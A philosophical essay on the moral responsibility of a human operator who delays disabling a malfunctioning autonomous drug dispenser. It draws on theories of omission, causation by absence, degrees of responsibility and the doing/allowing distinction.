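# The moral responsibility of an operator who delays disabling a harmful autonomous system

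## The operator, the machine and the delay

Operators are sometimes responsible for harm their machines do, even when they have done nothing harmful themselves. On many views, it is enough that they learned of the harm, were able to end it, and waited. Moral philosophers usually discuss this kind of waiting with examples from rescue and medicine, such as a child struggling in the water or a patient whose respirator someone has unplugged. The same problem arises for the operator of an autonomous system, a machine that selects and carries out its actions without a human command for each one. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, distinguishes three ways in which such a machine can be independent. It can work without a person's direct intervention, continuous oversight, or explicit instructions. As a machine becomes more independent, its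 operator has less to do while it works properly, and more depends on how she responds when it goes wrong.

Suppose a hospital ward has an automatic dispenser that works out each patient's dose and delivers it. A fault develops, and the dispenser gives overdoses at 9:50, 10:03, 10:15, 10:30 and 10:43. The operator is the person in charge of the running machine, with the means and the authority to stop it. She learns of the fault at 10:00 and presses the stop button at 10:40. The dispenser takes five minutes to stop, so it stops at 10:45. Her delay runs from when she knows of the harm and could stop the machine until she presses the button, which is forty minutes. It excludes the last five minutes because they depend on the mechanism.

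The operator is not responsible for all five overdoses, because the first happened before she knew anything was wrong. But she seems responsible for at least one of them, and she may also be responsible for the waiting itself, apart from any overdose that resulted from it.

### When waiting is a delay

This is a case of delay because the machine is doing harm, the operator knows it, she can stop it, and she does not do so at once. If any of these conditions were missing, the question about her responsibility would be different.

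| Condition | A variant in which it fails | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is doing harm | The alarm is false and every dose is correct. | She leaves a sound machine running, and no patient has a complaint. |
| The operator knows it | The warning sits unread until 10:40. | There is no delay before 10:40. The issue is whether she should have looked. |
| She can stop it | The wire behind the stop button has snapped, and there is no other switch. | Pressing would achieve nothing. At most she can fail to try. |
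| She does not stop it at once | She presses at 10:00. | There is no delay, though the 10:03 overdose still comes and someone will want it explained. |

"At once" allows the operator the seconds it takes to read a screen and cross a room. The definition leaves open the hard question of how much longer she may take to check a reading or find out what a sudden stop would do to other patients, and a delay can turn out to be justified.

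### Omitting, failing and refraining

The operator's late press is an act, but her not pressing during the forty minutes before it is an omission. Zimmerman (1981), in *Taking Some of the Mystery out of Omissions*, gives a broad definition, on which a person omits to do something when she has the ability and the opportunity to do it and does not. She need not have a duty to do it. Zimmerman's example is Jones, who runs a mile every weekday and never at weekends. On a Sunday he omits to run, although nobody expects him to and he has no obligation to.

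The philosopher Randolph Clarke uses "omission" more narrowly. According to *Omissions*, Nelkin and Rickless's review of his 2014 book of the same name, he counts a failure to act as an omission only if some norm, standard or ideal calls for the act. The dispenser operator's failure to press the button is an omission on both definitions, since her post calls on her to stop a machine that is overdosing patients. The broad definition has the advantage of separating two claims that an accuser might confuse: that she could have pressed the button and did not, and that she ought to have pressed it.

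Zimmerman also assigns two times to an omission, the time when the person could act and the time when the thing would get done. The two times differ for a machine that takes five minutes to stop. At 10:20 the operator omits to press the button, and she also omits to have the dispenser at rest at 10:25. She does not omit to have it at rest at 10:21, because nothing she could do at 10:20 would bring that about. So the delay contains a series of omissions, each with different outcomes still within her power. Which overdoses depend on these omissions is a question about causation.

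Several different operators would look the same from the doorway of the ward. One presses the button at 10:00 and gets no response because the wire has snapped. She has tried and failed to stop the machine, but she has not omitted to stop it, since she could not. Another operator, unaware that her wire has also snapped, decides not to press the button. Zimmerman describes a parallel case in which a man in a rocking chair watches a car accident and decides not to go to the victims, unaware that someone has fastened him to the chair. Zimmerman judges that the man omits to try to help but does not omit to help.

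Nelkin and Rickless discuss a similar pair of cases in which a man called John sees a child struggling in the water and decides not to bother helping. In the first, sharks would have eaten John if he had jumped in, and most readers excuse him from responsibility for the child's not being saved. In the second there are no sharks, but someone is monitoring John's thoughts and would have made him decide against a rescue if he had seriously considered one. Some philosophers hold John responsible in this case, even though he could not have saved the child. Clarke thinks there is a decent case for that verdict but leaves the matter uncertain. Being unable to prevent a harm may therefore not always excuse a person. A snapped wire is like the sharks, though, because it comes between the decision and the result and would have stopped even the most willing operator.

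An operator may also fail to disable a system without being aware of the failure. Clarke, in *Negative Agency*, gives sufficient conditions for such an unwitting omission: the person ought to do something, is able to and has the opportunity, believes that she can, does not do it, and is unaware that she is not doing it. The operator with the unread warning meets these conditions, because she believes she can stop the dispenser at any time, and would say so if asked, but it does not occur to her that she should.

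An operator who decides at 10:00 to leave the machine on until the pharmacist rings back is refraining from turning it off. Clarke's conditions for refraining still include the ability and opportunity to act and the belief that she can. They add an intention not to act, which prevents her from acting but leaves her free to change her mind, and awareness that she is not acting. She need not want the result. Zimmerman imagines that the man in the rocking chair is waiting for a call from his daughter's kidnappers. He may long to help the victims and still intentionally omit to help them, perhaps without deserving any blame.

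An operator who knows everything and does nothing has not necessarily refrained from acting. If she sits undecided for forty minutes with her hand over the button, she omits to press it, but Zimmerman denies that she does so intentionally, because she never settles on leaving the machine alone. The same timeline fits both her and the operator who made a decision at 10:00. An inquiry would have to find out which of them it was dealing with, and it is not obvious that the undecided operator should be judged less harshly.

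What the operator was doing during the delay matters less than one might expect. Clarke describes a patient who died without an injection while the doctor who should have given it was dining at a restaurant. The death did not depend on the dining, since the doctor might have gone dancing instead. So the operator's failure to press the button may not be identical to anything she was doing at 10:20, such as making a phone call or drinking coffee. Her responsibility also need not come from an earlier misdeed. Clarke (2021), in *Freedom, Responsibility, and Omitting to Act*, argues that responsibility for an omission can be basic, meaning that it does not derive from responsibility for anything the person did before.

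### Four senses of responsibility

"She was responsible" can mean that she caused the harm, that stopping it was her job, that she deserves blame, or that she owes somebody an explanation or money. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew up the best-known list of such senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his list to harms involving machines, with causal, role, legal and moral responsibility as the main headings. An operator who delays may owe an explanation or compensation even if she was not at fault, so it helps to give these obligations their own heading.

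Causing a harm is the least demanding of these relations. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates it with a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of poison that kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but nobody should condemn her. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be to blame. If the operator had switched the dispenser on at 9:45, after every proper check, she would be in roughly the same position as the scientist who stumbled, having caused the 9:50 overdose without being to blame for it. It is much less clear whether *not* pressing a button can also cause an overdose. This matters because Porter and colleagues make causation a necessary condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability.

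A duty concerns future conduct, so the operator already had hers at 9:30, before any harm had occurred. The duty comes with her post, and Porter and colleagues add that whoever assigns such a duty should make sure that it is clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If an operator faithfully watches the dispenser, as her duty requires, and a fault that no instrument could show her kills a patient, she has met her duty and is not to blame.

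A person who deserves blame is a fitting target of resentment, indignation and demands for an apology. Porter and colleagues give two conditions for deserving blame. First, the harm must be attributable to the person, meaning that she caused it by a voluntary choice and could reasonably have foreseen it. Second, she must have failed in a duty or in the care that people owe one another.

Being answerable for harm is a lighter burden than being liable to blame for it, and it comes first. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the example of coming home to find your car dented and hearing from a neighbour that he drove into it. It would be hasty to blame him, since he may have swerved to avoid a small boy. But you expect an explanation, and you can criticise him if he just shrugs and walks off. He is answerable for the damage, but he becomes liable to blame only if he gives a bad answer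 or none. Moral answerability in this sense is strict, because a person has to account even for harm she caused purely by accident. English drug law follows a similar order. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, the prosecution proves possession, and the accused can then escape conviction by proving that she neither knew, nor suspected, nor had reason to suspect, what she had.

The operator who pressed at 10:00 is in the neighbour's position. The family of the patient overdosed at 10:03 can ask her what happened, and she should tell them, though she has nothing to apologise for. Someone can also owe compensation without being at fault, or even without having caused the harm. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that one can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong, so the operator might deserve the blame for a delay while the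 hospital pays the damages.

The dispenser is responsible only in the sense that it can cause harm and has tasks to perform. Porter and colleagues argue that present AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives a different reason, which is that blame is pointless unless it can affect its target, and it cannot affect today's machines. Porter's thesis treats this as true of present machines but says it may not hold for future ones. The dispenser case assumes a present machine, so blame for the overdoses belongs either to human beings or to nobody. If it belongs to nobody, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

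### Control and knowledge

Aristotle held that force and ignorance make conduct non-voluntary, and most philosophers still treat control and knowledge as the two conditions of blame. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* illustrates both with a visitor who knocks over a Ming vase. He is blameless if a running child made him stumble into it, because he had no control, or if someone had just put the vase behind the door he opened and he could not have been expected to know it was there.

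The operator has control from 10:00 to 10:40, because the button works and nobody is restraining or threatening her. She loses control at 10:40 and can only watch the overdose at 10:43, but that does not clear her of responsibility for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* defends the view that a driver who knows she has epilepsy, and who injures a cyclist during a seizure, is responsible even though she had lost control of the wheel, because she chose to drive knowing the risk. Responsibility depends on control at the time of the choice, and the operator had that control for forty minutes.

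The knowledge condition has more parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a man who presses a wall button, starting a treadmill on which a woman is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, he would have to be aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, its possible consequences and, some philosophers add, an alternative. The operator is aware of all these things at 10:00. Some philosophers think it is enough to foresee that someone might be harmed, and on their view she need not foresee which patient will be next.

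Strictly, knowledge is too demanding a condition for moral responsibility. The encyclopedia repeats Gideon Rosen's example of a man who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a notorious liar. He had no good reason to believe it was arsenic, so he did not know it was, but he is still a murderer. Similarly, an operator who believes an unreliable alarm that happens to be right cannot excuse her delay by saying she lacked knowledge in the philosopher's sense.

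In a harder variant, she reads the alarm at 10:00, takes a phone call at 10:02, and forgets the dispenser until 10:40. Some philosophers hold that a person is ignorant unless she has the relevant belief in mind when she acts or fails to act. By their standard, the operator is ignorant for most of the delay. Others reply that this standard excuses too many people. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though she was not thinking about the allergy at the time.

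Ignorance can also be a person's own fault. If the warning went unread because the operator had muted the alarms at 9:30, most people would blame her for what followed. Zimmerman, in later work, and others argue that she is to blame for the ignorance only if she is to blame for the muting, and to blame for the muting only if she knew at the time that it was wrong and might leave her unaware. If she did not know, her blame must come from a still earlier lapse, and there may be no lapse that she knew was wrong. Clarke disagrees. As Nelkin and Rickless explain, he thinks a person can be to blame for an unwitting omission if she was free to act and her unawareness fell below a standard of attention that suits her abilities and situation. Nelkin and Rickless doubt that anyone can set this standard properly, because if it is based on a person's own record, a habitually careless operator is held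 to a lower one. The dispute does not affect the original case, because there the operator knows from 10:00.

Both conditions concern the person, so showing that something wrong happened does not settle whether anyone is to blame for it. The neighbour who swerved to miss the boy has a justification, because hitting the car was the right thing to do. If his well-maintained steering had failed instead, he would have had an excuse, because he would not have been at fault even though there was no good reason to hit the car. Likewise, the operator who never saw the warning, through no fault of her own, is blameless even though she ought to have stopped the machine. Someone may also be to blame without having done anything wrong. Some philosophers, including Zimmerman, tie blame to what a person believes she is doing. On their view, an operator is to blame if she believes a false alarm and lets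 the machine give doses for forty minutes, thinking that they are harming people and that she ought to stop them, even though the doses are correct and every patient is well.

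## Whether failing to stop a machine causes the harm

A common way to find out whether one thing caused another is to ask what would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Babcock, in *Cabining Criminal Omission Liability*, applies it to omissions as well as acts: an omission is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred had the person acted. To run the test on the dispenser, imagine that the operator presses stop at 10:00. The machine comes to rest at 10:05. The 9:50 overdose has already happened and the 10:03 overdose still comes, but the overdoses at 10:15, 10:30 and 10:43 do not. So three of the five overdoses depend on the delay. (This assumes that no nurse would have given the same wrong doses by hand.)

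The three overdoses depend on different parts of the forty minutes, as one can see by varying the time of the press.

| Time of the press | Time the dispenser stops | Overdoses after 10:00 | Overdoses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 10:05 | 10:03 | 10:15, 10:30, 10:43 |
| 10:09 | 10:14 | 10:03 | 10:15, 10:30, 10:43 |
| 10:20 | 10:25 | 10:03, 10:15 | 10:30, 10:43 |
| 10:35 | 10:40 | 10:03, 10:15, 10:30 | 10:43 |
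| 10:39 | 10:44 | 10:03, 10:15, 10:30, 10:43 | none |

The first nine minutes of waiting harmed no patient, and neither did the last two, because after 10:38 the final overdose could no longer be prevented. This is clear only in hindsight, because the operator did not know when the next overdose would come. The table therefore does not show that she was entitled to wait those nine minutes.

### Too many causes

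Under the but-for test, far too many people count as causes of the harm. Suppose the hospital's gardener was working outside the ward. He could have walked in at 10:00 and pressed the button, which would have prevented the same three overdoses. By the test, his failure to do so is as much a cause of them as the operator's waiting.

If an omission or absence causes whatever would not have happened without it, too many things count as causes. Philosophers often illustrate this problem with the Queen of England. Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, imagines failing to water a plant that she promised to water. If her failure caused the plant's death, then it seems that the Queen's failure did too, since the plant would also have lived if the Queen had watered it. Beebee (2004), in *Causing and Nothingness*, notes that the absence of a lion from the room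 would be one of the causes of your reading her words. The same problem arises in criminal law, where Babcock observes that someone's failure to give to a soup kitchen may well be a but-for cause of a poor person's starving.

Counting only the people who knew about the harm helps only a little. In *Agency without Action*, Bonicalzi and De Caro (2024) consider only "witting" omissions, in which a person knowingly decides not to interfere, and they still find an enormous number of bad events that each of us could help to prevent. If the dispenser has a loud alarm, a dozen visitors may understand it and still do nothing.

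One could accept that the gardener's inaction is a cause, but say that nobody has any reason to mention it. Beebee sees some truth in this. People can leave the gardener out of the story without denying that he belongs in it, and she allows that some people, if asked directly, would count a bystander's failure to act as a cause. But she doubts that they would say the same of every absence that made a difference. In her example, a neighbour's orchids die of thirst, but would have lived if a cow had wandered into the house and flicked a glass of water over them with its tail. She does not think many people would call the cow's absence a cause of their death. She admits that this is a claim about how people judge, and she offers no survey to support it.

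Beebee constructs another proposal on her opponents' behalf and rejects it. It counts an omission as a cause only if the omitted act could easily have happened. A small change in the operator's morning would have made her press the button, but it would have taken a much larger one for the gardener to press it. Under this proposal, an operator who never responds to alarms would cause nothing by ignoring this one, because there was never any real prospect of her acting, while a conscientious operator who dithered would cause three overdoses. Beebee also sees no principled way to decide what counts as "easily."

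### Omissions that explain without causing

Beebee's own solution is to deny that omissions cause anything. She thinks causation is a relation between events, and a failure to press a button is the absence of an event. The operator's failure still helps to explain the overdoses, because information about an event's causal history can explain the event without naming any of its causes. If Oswald shot Kennedy, it is true that Kennedy died because somebody shot him, although there was no separate event of "somebody or other's shooting him" in addition to Oswald's shot. Similarly, it is true that the 10:15 overdose happened because the operator did not press stop, meaning that the history of the overdose contains no press and that things would have gone differently if it had.

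The obvious problem with this view is that most people would say without hesitation that the operator's failure caused the overdose, and Beebee has to call that false, though she considers the mistake harmless. A less obvious problem is that, on her view, it is equally true that the overdose happened because the gardener did not press stop. That explanation is merely a poor one to give somebody who wants to know whom to blame. So Beebee can explain why an inquiry would name the operator and not the gardener, but only because the inquiry is already looking for someone to blame.

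Dowe reaches a similar conclusion from physics in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*. He holds that a cause must be linked to its effect by physical processes and interactions that involve conserved quantities, such as momentum. A thrown rock breaks a window by carrying momentum to it. The dispenser's pump likewise pushes the drug through a tube into the patient, but nothing travels to the patient from an operator who sits still. Dowe calls her relation to the overdose quasi-causation. An omission quasi-causes an outcome if some actual process caused the outcome and the omitted act would have prevented it by interacting with that process. The operator's failure fits this definition because the running pump caused the overdose and a press would have stopped the pump.

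Dowe says that even holding a woman's head under water for five minutes only quasi-causes her death, because it works by preventing her from getting oxygen. By the same reasoning, the dispenser only quasi-causes a patient's death if its overdose kills him by stopping his breathing. Dowe accepts these counterintuitive results because he thinks the distinction between causation and quasi-causation matters in metaphysics but hardly at all in practice. He suggests that quasi-causation may track moral responsibility just as causation does, given what people knew, what they intended and what care they owed. The operator may therefore be responsible for the overdoses even if she only quasi-causes them. But the gardener quasi-causes the same three overdoses, so the physics does not distinguish the two.

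### Causes and norms

Other philosophers count omissions as causes only when they depart from a norm. *Absence and Abnormality* cites Thomson and McGrath among those who think that norms can affect which absences are causes. Beebee formulates a view of this kind, on which the outcome must depend on the absence, and the absence must either be abnormal or breach some moral, legal or other norm. She gives the example of a park ranger who fails to inspect a decaying tree, which then falls on some rare flowers. Anyone might have inspected the tree, but it was the ranger's job, so we call the ranger's failure a cause. We would do so even on the ranger's first day, before the ranger had a habit of inspecting trees.

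This gives the expected answer about the ward, because pressing the button was the operator's job and not the gardener's. McGrath's norms need not be moral ones, so a thing that cannot sensibly be blamed can still be a cause. If the dispenser had a dose sensor that was supposed to cut off the pump and did not, the sensor's failure would be a cause too.

But suppose that at 9:55 a manager had put the gardener on the standby list for the dispenser and told him so. The pump, the wiring and the doses would be unchanged, but under the two conditions his pruning would now be a cause of three overdoses. Beebee thinks no theory of what causation is should allow this, although she grants that the conditions describe ordinary speech very well. Babcock makes the same objection about the law, writing that "a duty does not a cause make". He quotes the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who considers it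 a crude mistake to think that a legal duty alone could turn an omission into a cause.

The norm view may also be circular. If causation is a condition of moral responsibility, as Porter and colleagues hold, an accuser should be able to show that the operator caused the overdoses without first deciding what she should have done. On the norm view, the accuser cannot do this, and would have to argue that she is responsible because she caused the overdoses, and that she caused them because she ought to have pressed the button.

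The argument from her duty to the causal claim, and from there to blame, is not strictly circular, because her duty comes from her post and not from her being to blame. But the causal claim then adds very little. Without the duty, it means only that the overdoses would not have happened if she had acted, which is also true of the gardener.

Norms can also conflict. On a ward where operators usually let alarms ring for forty minutes, the operator's delay is normal by local habit but abnormal by her job description. A defender can reply that one broken norm is enough to make an omission a cause, but then a hospital could create new causes just by writing new rules. *Absence and Abnormality* argues that cases of double prevention, in which one thing prevents another from preventing an outcome, are counterexamples to two influential versions of the view.

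Norms influence what people call a cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) considers a formal definition of causation refined to account for what is normal and typical, because both are well known to affect people's causal judgments. That effect is good evidence about how people talk about causes, but weaker evidence about what causally connects an operator to a patient.

Babcock argues that the law does and should hold people liable for omissions only because of something they did earlier that was itself a cause of the harm, such as making a contract on which others relied. On this view, the operator would be liable because she accepted the shift. This avoids treating a mere duty as a cause, but it makes her liability depend on who would have taken the shift instead. If her replacement would have waited just as long, accepting the shift made no difference to the patients.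 Babcock's view also conflicts with Clarke's view that responsibility for an omission can be basic, meaning that it need not derive from an earlier act.

All these writers can agree that three overdoses would not have happened if the operator had pressed stop at 10:00, but they disagree about whether to call that causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* distinguishes a wide sense of causing, which requires only that a person be causally relevant to an outcome, from a narrow sense that may cover only the harm she does and not the harm she allows. It also notes that we are often responsible for things we allow, such as the death of our houseplants or a child's illiteracy. If responsibility requires causation at all, then, the wide sense should be enough. The operator is a cause of the three overdoses in that sense, but so is the gardener, so something other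 than causation must distinguish her from him.

### When pressing the button would not have helped

An operator may be responsible for a harm without causing it, even in the wide sense of "cause". Testing this requires cases in which the operator does nothing and the harm would have happened even if they had acted.

In the first variant, the operator decides not to press her stop button, unaware that the wire behind it has snapped. Pressing it would not have prevented any of the overdoses. This variant is modeled on Sharks, a case in which John ignores a drowning child whom he could not have reached alive. *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* traces Sharks to a 1998 book by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Sartorio judges that, in a similar case, the person on the beach is responsible for not trying to save the child but not for the child's death. By the same reasoning,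 the operator is to blame for not trying to stop the machine but is not responsible for the overdoses.

Now suppose that the button works, but a colleague at a second console would have restarted the dispenser within a minute because he hates giving doses by hand. She never presses the button, so he never acts. Again, the overdoses would have happened even if she had pressed it. Fischer and Ravizza have a parallel case, Penned-in Sharks, in which someone would have released the sharks from their pen if John had jumped in. It can seem arbitrary to judge John's responsibility differently in Sharks just because the sharks there are already loose.

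*The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* goes further, arguing that if John is not responsible for failing to save the child in Sharks, he is not responsible in Penned-in Sharks, and therefore not in Sloth, where the water is safe but something would have stopped him from deciding on a rescue. Anyone who wants to hold John responsible in Sloth, as some philosophers do, has to reject one of these steps or hold him responsible even in Sharks, where the sharks are loose. For the dispenser, the argument implies that if the snapped wire excuses the operator, the colleague's presence does too. This is uncomfortable because the colleague has not touched anything, and nobody would be responsible for three overdoses that a willing operator and a decent colleague would have prevented.

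In Sartorio's own example, Two Buttons, a second person actually fails to act. A dangerous chemical is leaking at a plant and will explode unless two workers in different rooms press their buttons at the same moment. They have no time to contact each other, but each knows what to do. Each independently decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. Either worker can truthfully say that pressing alone would not have prevented the explosion.

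Sartorio holds both workers responsible for the explosion. Otherwise, each would escape responsibility because the other also did wrong, even though their two wrongs together led to the explosion. She compares this with a variant in which there is only one worker, and a mechanism that should press the second button jams. The worker who keeps reading behaves just as badly, but he is lucky, in a sense, because the mechanical failure means that he is not responsible for the explosion.

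Sartorio then argues that the worker's omission did not cause the explosion in either version. When the other button is jammed, the omission could count as a cause only because pressing would have worked if the other button had worked too. By that reasoning, a doctor who does not operate on an inoperable tumour causes the patient's death, since the operation would have succeeded if the tumour had been easier to reach. Sartorio thinks any omission would then count as a cause of anything that came after it. And if the omission is not a cause when the other button jams, it is not a cause when the other worker is lazy, just as whether my rock helped to break a window does not depend on whether a person or a catapult threw the other rock. So the worker in Two Buttons is responsible for the explosion even though nothing he did or failed to do caused it.

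The leak and the workers' joint failure to press both buttons together caused the explosion. Sartorio compares this to a concertgoer who offends his neighbour by not clapping. Moving only one hand would not have helped, and the offence comes from his failure to move both. She concludes that a person who is responsible for an outcome must be responsible for something that caused it, which may be a failure shared with others. She applies this only to outcomes such as deaths and explosions. If it also applied to omissions, a person responsible for an omission would have to be responsible for a cause of it, then for a cause of that cause, and so on without end.

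A hospital could create a Two Buttons case by requiring an operator and her deputy to turn separate keys to stop the dispenser. If both do nothing, Sartorio would hold both responsible for the overdoses. If the deputy's lock has jammed, Sartorio would hold the operator responsible only for failing to try. Some readers will doubt that the operator's responsibility for the overdoses can depend on whether the deputy or the lock failed, since her conduct and its effects are the same in both cases. They can insist that responsibility for an outcome requires making a difference to it, so when neither acts, each is to blame only for not trying. But then nobody is responsible for overdoses that happened only because two people didn't bother to turn their keys.

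Sartorio's argument does not settle the case in which a colleague would have restarted the machine if the operator had disabled it. The colleague is a person rather than a mechanical fault such as a jammed lock, which counts against excusing the operator. But he was only ready to do wrong, so there is no second wrong that could give him a share of the responsibility.

### Degrees of responsibility

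Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, handle such cases with a number. They begin from a looser test, on which a person's conduct can be a cause even if the outcome does not depend on it as things stand. It is enough, roughly, that the outcome would depend on it if certain other facts were different. Her degree of responsibility is then

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts that one would have to change before the outcome depended on her conduct. If her conduct is not a cause even in this looser sense, the degree is 0.

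Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of her supporters could have changed the result by voting the other way, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If she wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote can decide the result, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

Suppose the operator and her deputy each have a stop button, either button is enough to stop the dispenser, and neither of them presses. If the operator alone had pressed hers, the 10:15 overdose would not have happened. No other fact needs to change, so k is 0 and her degree of responsibility is 1. The same is true of the deputy. Now suppose that stopping the dispenser takes both buttons. The operator's press would have made a difference only if the deputy had pressed too, and vice versa. That is one other change, so k is 1 for each of them and each has a degree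 of responsibility of 1/2.

These degrees of responsibility are not shares of a fixed total, since in the first arrangement they add up to 2. The first arrangement is safer, because one attentive person is enough to stop the dispenser, but if nobody stops it, each person has the higher degree of responsibility. Adding more people who could have stopped it alone does not lower that degree. If a thousand people could each have stopped the dispenser with one press, each has a degree of 1. If all thousand presses were needed, each has a degree of 1/1000.

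Chockler and Halpern's looser test conflicts with Sartorio's argument because it makes each worker's omission in Two Buttons a cause of the explosion. It can also make the omission of the operator whose wire has snapped a cause of the overdose. If a modeller treats the state of the wire as a fact that could change, one change (an intact wire) is enough to make the overdose depend on her, and her degree of responsibility is 1/2, the same as that of an operator with a lazy deputy. If the modeller treats the broken wire as fixed, her degree of responsibility is 0. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the right choice of variables is not always obvious. In this case that choice determines whether she has any responsibility at all, so we cannot answer that question with the formula alone.

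A second number, the degree of blame, depends on what the person believed before she acted. It is the average of her degrees of responsibility across the situations she considered possible, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

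Suppose the operator is certain that her deputy will not press the button, and thinks it equally likely that one press is enough and that two are needed. Her degree of blame for the overdose is then ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. If instead she is alone and the button's wire has snapped, but she is sure the button works, her degree of blame is 1, even if her degree of responsibility is 0. Her degree of blame reflects how bad her decision was, given what she believed. Sartorio would say she is to blame for not trying, not for the overdoses.

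A lawyer might also argue that the calculation of blame should use what a person ought to have believed. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. His degree of blame for a patient's death is 0 when calculated from his own beliefs, but high when calculated from the beliefs he would have had if he had known the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure.

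Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degree of responsibility qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. This is modest support for the measure, but it does not show that people would assign the operator and her deputy exactly half the responsibility each.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave a person's intentions and the alternatives open to her out of their degree of responsibility, and they say that moral judgment seems to need both. An operator who delays out of spite has the same degree of responsibility as one who delays because she fears that a sudden stop would cut off another patient's drug. The degree also doesn't depend on whose job it was to stop the machine. If one press from the gardener would have been enough, his degree of responsibility for the 10:15 overdose is 1, the same as the operator's.

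## Doing harm, allowing harm and leaving a machine running

Both the operator and the gardener could have prevented the same three overdoses, so causation does not distinguish them. Many moral philosophers would ask whether each did harm or merely allowed it. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, even when the harm is equally bad and avoiding it would take an equal sacrifice. *If This Is My Body* (Woollard, 2013) illustrates the doctrine with Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he gets to hospital at once. In one case, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who cannot get out of its way. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but he drives on to the hospital and the boulder kills Victor. In the other case, the boulder is blocking the road, and Bob clears his way by pushing it down the slope onto Victor. Most people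 think that Bob may drive on but may not push the boulder, although in both cases Victor dies and Bob's own life is at stake.

*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* argues that anyone who rejects the doctrine must radically revise ordinary morality, either by permitting us to kill people to protect our personal projects or by requiring us to make constant sacrifices to save strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a narrower test from Frances Kamm. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it onto another track, where it would kill five others. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, it would not matter which she chose, but she clearly ought to leave the trolley alone. Similarly, an operator who cannot stop a faulty dispenser should not redirect its overdoses from five patients in one room to five in the next.

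The doctrine matters most for the operator when she has a reason to wait. Suppose a sudden stop would also interrupt a heart drug that another patient needs. The danger to him might justify allowing the overdoses but not giving them.

Whether an operator acted or omitted to act is a separate question from whether she did harm or allowed it, so the fact that she sat still does not show that she merely allowed it. Philippa Foot gives the example of an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up. He does not merely allow something else to spoil it. Conversely, someone may let a starving child die by acting, as when she rings her attorney to cancel a charitable payment.

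### Four relations to a harmful process

Foot, whose 1967 article began the modern debate, treats a harm as the result of a particular sequence of events and asks how a person is related to that sequence. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, sets out the four relations that Foot eventually distinguished. A person does harm if she *initiates* a sequence (sets it going) or *sustains* it (keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped). She allows harm if she *enables* a sequence (removes an obstacle that was holding it back) or *forbears to prevent* it (could step in once it is under way but does not).

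The operator who simply leaves the dispenser on from 10:00 to 10:40 forbears to prevent the overdoses. (If she was the one who switched it on at 9:45, she also initiated the sequence, which may affect what she owes the patients later.)

Suppose the drug reservoir is nearly empty at 10:20 and would run dry before the next dose, but the operator refills it. This sustains the sequence, so on Foot's view she does the harm at 10:30 and 10:43, although she only allowed the harm at 10:15, earlier in the same delay.

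In another variant, the dispenser pauses at 10:12 and prompts the operator to choose whether to continue. She clicks "continue", and the 10:15 overdose follows. She did more than leave the faulty process alone, although she did not start it. In a similar case from Woollard, a rock is rolling towards a fork in a tunnel, and Jones pushes it down the branch where someone is trapped. On Foot's account, such a person initiates a new stage of the sequence.

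The operator cannot defend herself by saying that the dispenser would have carried on without her after a minute, so her click made no difference. In Woollard's example, Sassan shoots Victor just before Baxter would have shot him, and Victor dies at the same time and of the same kind of wound as he would have anyway. Sassan still kills him, because the sequence that actually led to the death began when Sassan pulled the trigger. Likewise, the sequence that actually led to the 10:15 overdose included the operator's click.

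It is less clear why clicking "continue" does more than remove an obstacle. An engineer could describe the pause as a hold on the pump and the click as releasing that hold, which would make the click a case of enabling. But the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer points out that many guns work the same way. Pulling the trigger moves a catch, which frees a spring, which fires the bullet. Nobody thinks that a gunman merely allows his victim to die. Foot's view can survive this example only if removing an obstacle sometimes counts as doing harm.

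### Overriding the cut-out

Suppose a drug dispenser's automatic cut-out begins to shut down the pump at 10:10 and the operator overrides it. On the usual reading of Foot, she has removed an obstacle to the overdoses and so enabled them, which counts only as allowing harm, though most people would want to judge her more harshly.

Jeff McMahan imagines a man jumping from a burning building towards a free-standing net that a firefighter has placed below. If the man's enemy takes the net away, McMahan thinks the enemy kills him. If the firefighter moves it to a neighbouring building to catch two other people, McMahan thinks the firefighter lets him die. Similarly, he thinks an enemy who sneaks into a hospital and turns off a respirator kills the patient, while a doctor who turns it off with official approval lets the patient die. McMahan explains that removing a barrier counts as allowing harm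 only if the person removing it also provided it, and if the barrier either still needs her efforts or has not yet begun to work, because otherwise the victim was already safe without her.

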